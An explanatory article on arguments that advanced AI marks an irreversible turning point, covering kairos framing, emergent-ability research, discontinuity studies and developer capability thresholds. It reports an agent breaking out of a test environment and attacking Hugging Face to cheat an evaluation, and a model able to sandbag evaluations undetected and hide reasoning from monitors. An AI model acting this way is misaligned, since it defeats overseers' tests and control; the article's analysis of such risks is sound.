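# Threshold arguments that advanced AI marks a turning point for civilisation

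## What it means to call advanced AI a turning point

Proponents of threshold arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) claim that the present is a turning point for civilisation because AI systems will pass a series of capability levels, with consequences that nobody can undo. A turning point here means a period whose events largely settle how the long-run future goes. The idea goes back to conversations among mathematicians in the 1950s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by futurists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. By 2026 heads of AI companies were saying that the turning point was already under way, legislators were citing the idea in support of bills, and a pope had devoted an encyclical to AI.

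### Three claims of 2026

Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), on 25 May. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), it is about safeguarding the human person "in the time of artificial intelligence", and Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on capital and labour. A year earlier, he had explained the parallel to the cardinals, saying that Leo XIII had faced the first great industrial revolution and that the Church now faced another, which included AI. The comparison puts AI among the technologies that ages are named after. It does not alone imply a deadline, since Leo XIII wrote about a century after the first steam-powered factories.

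Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was far more definite about the date. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in a podcast interview released on 25 July. "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the remark followed an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, in The Indian Express, quotes him at greater length. Altman saw no single tipping point on the curve of progress, but he placed the present in "another one of those decisive periods". He thought it was still undecided whether one company or model would end up in charge, or many people. Yet in a blog post of June 2025 he had already written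 that humanity was "past the event horizon". The two statements are consistent only if he considers the arrival of superintelligence settled and control over it still open.

Altman did not define "singularity", and reporters interpreted it differently. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of AI that surpasses humans, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described a point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. A system could meet one of these conditions without the others. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used a stricter definition than any of these, under which an AI must set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had given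 them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives announcing the singularity had said what they meant by it, and the differing definitions support his complaint.

The November claim came with better evidence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Some reports over the following days still described the proof as unverified or under scrutiny, although its correctness was already settled. The Oxford mathematician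 James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood it (International Business Times Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, responded on 22 November with a long post. "How humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence," he wrote (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Reasoning from the proof, he argued that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research and improve themselves. He thought specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation still hold them back in other fields. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*), but added a day later that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat,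 2026, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*).

The proof is strong evidence about mathematics, but Wang extrapolates a long way from it to every other field. Volunteers could settle the matter in a day because a Lean proof either passes the checker or fails. Biology and economics have no such checker, and the experimentation that Wang lists among the remaining gaps may turn out to be most of the work.

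### Kairos and chronos

Two Greek words for time help to show how these statements differ from ordinary forecasts. Chronos is time as a clock or calendar measures it, and kairos is the right or decisive moment for doing a particular thing. In a 1969 article on the two words, the philosopher John E. Smith treated the contrast as one of quantity against quality: chronos concerns how long or how fast, while kairos is a time when something can happen that could not happen at just any time. Greek teachers of rhetoric treated kairos as a practical matter. Isocrates argued that a good speech has to fit its occasion, so a student who had learned fixed rules and fine phrases still lacked the art.

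Paul Tillich, a German Protestant theologian, turned kairos into a way of interpreting history. He took the word from the New Testament, where it means time that has come to fulfilment, and in a 1922 essay he applied it to Germany after the First World War and the revolution of 1918. He and other religious socialists believed that the collapse of the old order had created an opportunity for a new one, which they were obliged to take. The order they hoped for did not come about. In 1933 his old friend, the theologian Emanuel Hirsch, welcomed Hitler's rise in very similar terms, and Tillich protested in an open letter the following year. He kept the concept but grew warier of it. In the last volume of his *Systematic Theology* (1963), he acknowledged that people can misjudge or distort a kairos, and wrote that no date predicted in the experience of one had ever proved correct.

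A kairos framing presents the current period as such a moment and adds to a forecast the demand that people act now. Someone who predicts that AI will match human researchers by 2028 has made a claim in chronos, which a listener can believe without doing anything. In the sentence about the next year, Wang gives unusual weight to what people do in that year, since the same act would matter less later, but does not predict any capability.

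Calling the present a turning point does not settle what should be done. Altman wanted to put AI into many hands. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* similarly cites an "incredible moment in history" as the reason to widen access. Senator Bernie Sanders, reacting to Wang's post, wanted a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, the news site Common Dreams reported. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in the same article, objected that Wang had proposed no alternative to the path he warned against, least of all that Meta should slow down. The objection is fair, because declaring a turning point without saying how to respond conveys little beyond urgency. This is one reason some critics hear an apocalyptic narrative in such language.

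### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded the earliest well-known version of the idea. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching some essential singularity in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The term comes from mathematics, where, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, a singularity is the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has shot off toward infinity. Ulam's account was about technology in general and did not mention intelligent machines.

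In 1965, I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked this idea to the singularity in 1993. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, summarise Vinge's singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself so fast that people can neither predict nor control what follows. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book and predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, whereas Altman has described a change that people absorb as routine while it happens.

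Riemer and Peter, two academics at the University of Sydney, used Vinge's definition to argue that Altman was wrong. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and people still start every training run that produces a better model. They also denied that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other.

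Their first objection counts against Altman's claim about the present. It is weaker against predictions, because AI can improve itself recursively without any model rewriting itself while running. AI only has to do the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Even by that standard, AI was not yet improving itself without people in August, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described people selecting the research goals, validating the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. Someone making a threshold claim can also avoid relying on the ladder by comparing people and machines task by task.

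Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) moved the emphasis from Vinge's main concern, that people could not foresee what would follow the singularity, to the problem of control. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that people would probably get only one chance, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing those goals. His argument concerns the whole future of civilisation because people could not correct such a mistake later.

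### The argument in five premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defines it more strictly, as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* includes a caution that no technical test for the arrival of superintelligence is generally accepted. Wang wrote only that it was arriving, but Elon Musk declared on 22 November that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported, which is more than a proof in one field can establish. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

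The threshold argument has five premises:

1. Threshold: some levels of AI capability change the effects on the world in kind.
2. Sequence: crossing one such level brings the next one closer.
3. Irreversibility: nobody can undo some of the consequences.
4. Window: action beforehand can still change which outcome follows.
5. Timing: the crossing is near.

Wang's post and his follow-up contain all five. The change in kind is progress too fast for people to understand or monitor, and Sequence comes from the automation of AI research. His doubt that people could keep control suggests Irreversibility. The path "is not inevitable", so there is a Window, and the Timing is the coming year.

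Threshold and Irreversibility together imply that a turning point will come at some time. Sequence adds that the crossings will come closer together, leaving less time to learn from mistakes between one and the next. Window and Timing add that people now alive will be the ones who deal with it. A duty to act follows only if some of the possible outcomes are also much better than others, a judgement that those who make the argument usually leave unstated. A permanent change for the better would be a turning point too, and Altman expects his singularity to be "hugely positive".

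Someone can reject any one premise and still hold an intelligible but weaker view. Without the Threshold premise, AI's effects grow steadily with its abilities. Acting early may still be better than acting late, as with a debt that gathers interest, but no particular level of capability marks a deadline.

Without Sequence, each crossing is a separate event. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. The atomic bomb changed the nature of war in 1945, and nobody has been able to remove the knowledge of how to build it since, but the bomb did not design its successor. Governments had decades to negotiate treaties and develop habits of restraint. Separate AI thresholds would be dangerous in a similar way, but there would be some time after each crossing to prepare for the next.

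A turning point differs from other large changes because it can't be reversed. If people can correct what AI does to work, politics or security, the harm from a bad first decade is limited to that decade. Leo XIII could usefully write about factory labour a century into the factory age because legislatures could still shorten hours and raise wages, though nobody could repay the workers already harmed.

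A person who rejects Window but accepts the rest is a fatalist, who believes that the change is coming, that it is permanent, and that nothing anyone does will alter it. The fatalist makes a forecast but doesn't call for any action. Wang was arguing against a version of this view when he described the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as "lazy thinking".

Without Timing, the argument applies to some later generation, and the sensible response may be to study the problem and save resources for them. Marcus comes close to this position. He doubts that there will be a "single magic moment", and if there is one, he does not expect it this decade. Timing also connects the argument to Derek Parfit's suggestion that people now live at the hinge of history.

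A threshold argument depends on the order of events, because it gives a reason to act before a particular threshold is crossed, after which the same action would come too late. An expected-loss argument multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by its severity and supports precaution whenever the product is large enough, regardless of the date.

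## What makes a level of AI capability a threshold

The Threshold premise is that AI's effects on the world become different in kind at some levels of capability. People use the word "threshold" for three different things, and they often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, well above the earlier trend. An effects threshold is a level at which steady growth in capability starts to produce very different results. A conventional line is a level that people choose, such as a test score, to make clear when a rule applies. The premise requires an effects threshold but not a capability jump, although much of the research has been about jumps.

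### How steady improvement can have sudden effects

Suppose a job has 32 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job with probability 0.9³², or about 3%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99³², or about 72%. This modest improvement in accuracy at each step gives an employer reason to assign the system a job they would never have given it before.

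| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Length of job completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 97% | 38% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial, yet it cuts the errors to a tenth and makes jobs ten times as long feasible.

These figures are based on two assumptions, that steps fail independently and that the system cannot repair a mistake. Real systems violate both. A programming agent can run tests and fix what fails, so it can complete long jobs even when its individual steps are fairly unreliable. The table also contains no jump in the strict sense, because success passes through every value between 3% and 72%. The success rate at which the effects change depends on the user. A programmer who can check the result in seconds may accept one success in five,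 while a hospital may want better than 99.9% at every step. One smooth curve can therefore produce many effects thresholds, spread over years.

A nuclear chain reaction has a much sharper threshold than the 32-step job, where no particular reliability is special. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction eventually dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if each causes more than one. At an average of 0.99, a thousand splits dwindle to about 370 after a hundred generations. At 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after a hundred generations and 21 million after a thousand.

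A threshold like this needs a process whose output feeds back into it. Recursive self-improvement would qualify if each round of AI research produced enough improvement to power a larger one, a condition discussed under the Sequence premise. The nuclear analogy cannot show that AI has a critical ratio, but it shows that people can sometimes foresee an abrupt change. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added layers and could work out roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

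### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known evidence for capability jumps comes from language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. Scores typically stay close to what guessing would achieve as models grow, then climb steeply past some critical size. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

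Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested, so the failure of what had been the largest model was poor evidence about what a larger one could do.

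Wei and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in such graphs. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. In the six tasks they checked, small models had been giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which do not require long answers.

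In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how answers were scored. They used the same arithmetic as in the 32-step job. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability of about p^L. They admit that tokens are not really independent. But when they rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting the wrong tokens, the sudden rise became a steady one. Larger tests showed that small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums at all, got some right.

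"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match. The other gave full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option. This second rule is also all-or-nothing, which partly answers the objection about classification tasks.

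This is good evidence against the idea that abilities appear suddenly, but it is not evidence against effects thresholds. Someone who needs the right total on an invoice can't use one with a wrong digit, so exact match is the right measure for that purpose. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) makes a similar point about measures that count wrong tokens. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low.

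Other researchers found jumps that remained when the measure changed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of three sizes through training. On two exam-style benchmarks, scores began to rise sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level, and the rise began at the same level under continuous measures.

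Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained at least 200 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, most models either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, while the proportion of successes rose smoothly with size. A graph with one model per size could therefore look smooth or abrupt by chance. In 2025, Sun and Wang compared thousands of published models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The same year, Gu and colleagues found a sharp transition in how models learn facts from a small, dense portion of their training data. When that portion was below a critical share of the data, the models memorised almost nothing from it, even when each fact appeared thousands of times.

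Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) draw on the study of complex systems in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. As Berti and colleagues explain it, their position is that a curve of scores cannot show whether an ability is emergent, because researchers must identify a new internal mechanism that accounts for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

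These results can be reconciled, because a single model can acquire a single skill abruptly while averages over many models change gradually. None of these experiments found a jump in general ability, and some famous graphs have too few points to establish a jump in any ability. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, with no data points between the last two sizes.

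Sceptics have also drawn too much from the smooth curves, because a smooth fall in errors can still make a system suddenly useful or dangerous, as the 32-step job shows. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, points out that training loss has fallen along predictable curves while computing power grew more than a millionfold, and he concludes that no critical threshold has appeared, but this evidence only counts against a jump in the loss itself.

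### Jumps in earlier technologies

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often to expect a capability jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) extended the earlier trend on some measure and calculated how many years early each advance arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the advance arrived 95 years early. The investigation classed jumps of more than ten years as substantial, jumps of at least a hundred years as large, and jumps that clearly broke with a well-established trend as robust.

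The researchers examined 38 trends and found a substantial jump in 20 of them and a large one in 15. Twelve trends, or 32%, contained a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. The researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate list of 50 technologies. Its author found big jumps in 12 of them, guessed that about four would pass the stricter test, and suspected that even four was too many.

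Nuclear weapons were the clearest case of a sudden jump in the AI Impacts study. They raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, though they did not clearly make explosives cheaper for their power. The two AI cases showed no substantial jump. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, won an image-recognition competition in 2012 with a result roughly in line with the earlier trend, but that trend covered only two years, which is very little to extrapolate from.

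The choice of trend can create jumps, just as the choice of test score can. The researchers found eleven substantial jumps in the tonnage of British warships between 1637 and 1876 when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they fitted a hyperbola. The count also depended on what they measured. Of the 39 large jumps they found, 32 were in single features of products, such as the height of buildings, and none were in six measures closer to what a product is for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six measures is a small sample, but the finding suggests that jumps are easier to find in a single feature than in overall usefulness.

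AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the chance of a jump at any particular point in a technology's development as quite low, and finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The evidence supports that level of confidence, since past technologies make a sudden leap to AGI unlikely without ruling it out. They do not show how AI's effects will grow.

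### Sudden arrival and sudden aftermath

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that the classic arguments for sudden AI progress conflated two claims (*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, 2020). One is that AGI will emerge suddenly, meaning that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a leap to an extremely capable one (*Sudden emergence*, Issa Rice's wiki). The other is that AGI will have an explosive aftermath, in which its capabilities rapidly increase once it exists. Garfinkel thought the claims were independent, though people had tended to treat each as depending on the other, and he considered sudden emergence the less likely.

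The claim that AGI will emerge suddenly is separate from the claim that its aftermath will be explosive, and some arguments support only one of them. The idea that AGI could redesign itself supports an explosive aftermath but gives no reason to expect AGI to arrive suddenly. Events since 2020 also fit poorly with sudden emergence, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were clearly consequential but fell short of AGI by most definitions. These events don't rule out an explosive aftermath.

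Whether progress is gradual or sudden affects how people might prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that under gradual progress people can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments before anything more powerful arrives. A sudden takeoff would give little warning. Gradual progress is difficult to manage in another way, because the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states and can't be controlled from a single place. Gradual progress may also be quick. If reliability per step rose steadily from 90% to 99% within a year, the 32-step job would go from nearly hopeless to routine without any sudden jump.

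### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI does not mark an effects threshold. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and its use quickly changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be less visible and its effects less immediate. OpenAI had recently released its o3 model, which some commentators called a form of AGI and others considered a marginal improvement.

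Part of the trouble is how AGI is defined. OpenAI defined it in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition depends as much on the state of the world as on the machine. For example, however able an AI system is, it cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test, and those based on benchmark scores encourage developers to train for the benchmark.

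Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that capability does not determine effects. New technologies change the economy only as firms and institutions adopt them, which took decades for electricity and computing. This gradual adoption is central to their view of AI as a normal technology. Similarly, penicillin treated syphilis effectively, but AI Impacts found no jump in the trend of American deaths from the disease equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. On catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They see no critical point beyond which humanity must lose control, because people can withhold power at any level of capability.

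The argument about power is weaker than the one about adoption. Capability is different from power, but a capable enough system can use its capability to gain power. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026 obtained access that nobody had meant to give it. The incident shows that deciding to withhold power from a system is not enough to keep the system from getting it. It does not prove that a critical point exists, because companies may still be able to prevent this with better security.

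They also concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might cause some discontinuities in impact, so they favour early-warning systems for it. They add that a system could satisfy a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse. Their case is therefore strong against treating AGI as the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a threshold at some other level of capability.

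A defender of AGI as a milestone can reply that a boundary may be vague even when its two sides differ greatly. Nobody can name the minute at which dusk becomes night, but driving without headlights is far more dangerous at midnight than at noon. Similarly, people might argue for years about which system was the first AGI even if life before and after AGI had little in common. This answers the complaint that nobody will know when AGI has arrived, but it gives no reason to believe that the difference will be large, and it does not address the argument about slow adoption. A vague boundary also provides no exact deadline, so if the crossing takes years, anyone who needs to act beforehand has to act before those years begin.

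### Lines drawn by convention

People often deal with a vague boundary by drawing an exact one. A traffic law may require headlights from half an hour after sunset, although the light does not change suddenly at that minute. Lawmakers can set the time too early or too late, but they are not wrong to set an exact time just because the light fades gradually.

A threshold set by convention can also have effects of its own. *Why there is no AGI*, from the newsletter natlikethat, reports that under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI and so withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. The companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. While the clause was in force, a declaration of AGI could have mattered a great deal to both companies, regardless of what the system could do for anyone else.

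AI developers have set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with stricter safeguards for models that reach them. Because effects can rise steeply, as in the 32-step job, a threshold gives useful warning only if it is set well below the level at which serious harm becomes likely.

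## Capability thresholds that AI developers have defined and crossed

Several AI developers have made something like the Threshold premise company policy. They publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability, how to test for them, and the safeguards a model needs at each level. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced that their models reached some of these levels, which allows a first check of the premise against events.

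### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon. The Threshold premise is about changes in kind, so only the Critical level fits it under OpenAI's definitions.

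OpenAI assesses a model's capability level by running automated tests and comparing the results with scores it chose in advance as warning signs. The biology tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the idea to the release. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more from the same model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including any closer study by experts, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

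OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High threshold, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to trusted customers. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

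OpenAI is concerned with smaller harms than those in the threshold argument. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or irremediable, so an immediate disaster can qualify even if a society could recover from it within years.

### Crossings declared as a precaution

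| Date | Model | Level | The developer's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology | No definitive evidence | Release with High safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, cyber | Could not rule it out | Release with monitoring and trusted access |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, cyber | Met | Release with limits on advanced cyber use |
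| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic CB-1 | Met | Vetted users only; a more restricted version for everyone |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic CB-2 | Not met, with some uncertainty | No stricter biological safeguards |

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, it treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was now relying on safeguards to make the release safe, whereas three months earlier it had written that its models' own limitations made them safe to release in the areas it tracked. It repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company applied a stricter tier of safeguards,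 called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons.

OpenAI gave more warning about its High threshold for cybersecurity. In November 2025 it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached the threshold but expected its models to do so "in the near future", and it then began planning as though each new model might be High. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough. Sam Altman was less cautious, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

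Precaution makes sense for a company deciding on safeguards, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. But a precautionary declaration is weaker evidence of when a threshold was crossed, because it marks only when the developer could no longer show that its model was below the threshold. The model may have been well below it, and if the tests underestimated earlier models, one of those may have crossed first. A kairos framing needs a decisive moment, but the record for High gives only a period of months in which that moment may have occurred, and it may not have occurred by the end of that period.

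### The first Critical model

OpenAI likewise announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet that level.

A model qualifies as Critical in cyber if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

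Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page, broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

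This evidence is much stronger than anything OpenAI offered for the High levels, because working attacks are hard to explain away. It still falls a little short of the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI made a judgement on the whole of the evidence, as the framework allows.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, including some training, and strengthened its safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also added monitoring that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning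 that this might interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI judges for itself whether that was enough, since its rules require that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, which leaves little to hold the company to. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when OpenAI already suspected that Astra had become Critical, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

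OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could also deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to do so. Nothing suggests that it did this unprompted. But if a model can fail a test deliberately, a low score is only weak evidence that it is below a threshold, though a high score remains as informative as before. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a related problem at Anthropic, whose November models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. The company accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

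### Anthropic's line for novel weapons

Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged in September that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

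The definition of CB-2 had changed that spring. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, traces the change to version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording, which Anthropic called a clarification, requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

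In June Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was not CB-2 either, but described the judgement as "much less clear" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to the older definition. It is debatable whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under the old wording, but whether a model crosses it depends on the wording as well as on the model.

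The evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November, is mixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model on two scientific tasks, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations for new ideas. This suggests that the model speeds up scientific work but that its judgement is too poor for it to replace a leading specialist.

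Mowshowitz agreed that the model was not CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the September decision, noted that the decision relied on labour-intensive tests with people. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that it could find dated from May. If a developer does not say in advance what would count as crossing a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a model is still below it or the developer has not yet decided to declare it crossed.

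### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for direct access to Mythos. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Fable and Mythos are on the same side of any capability threshold because they share an underlying model, but their different safeguards and access rules mean they pose different risks.

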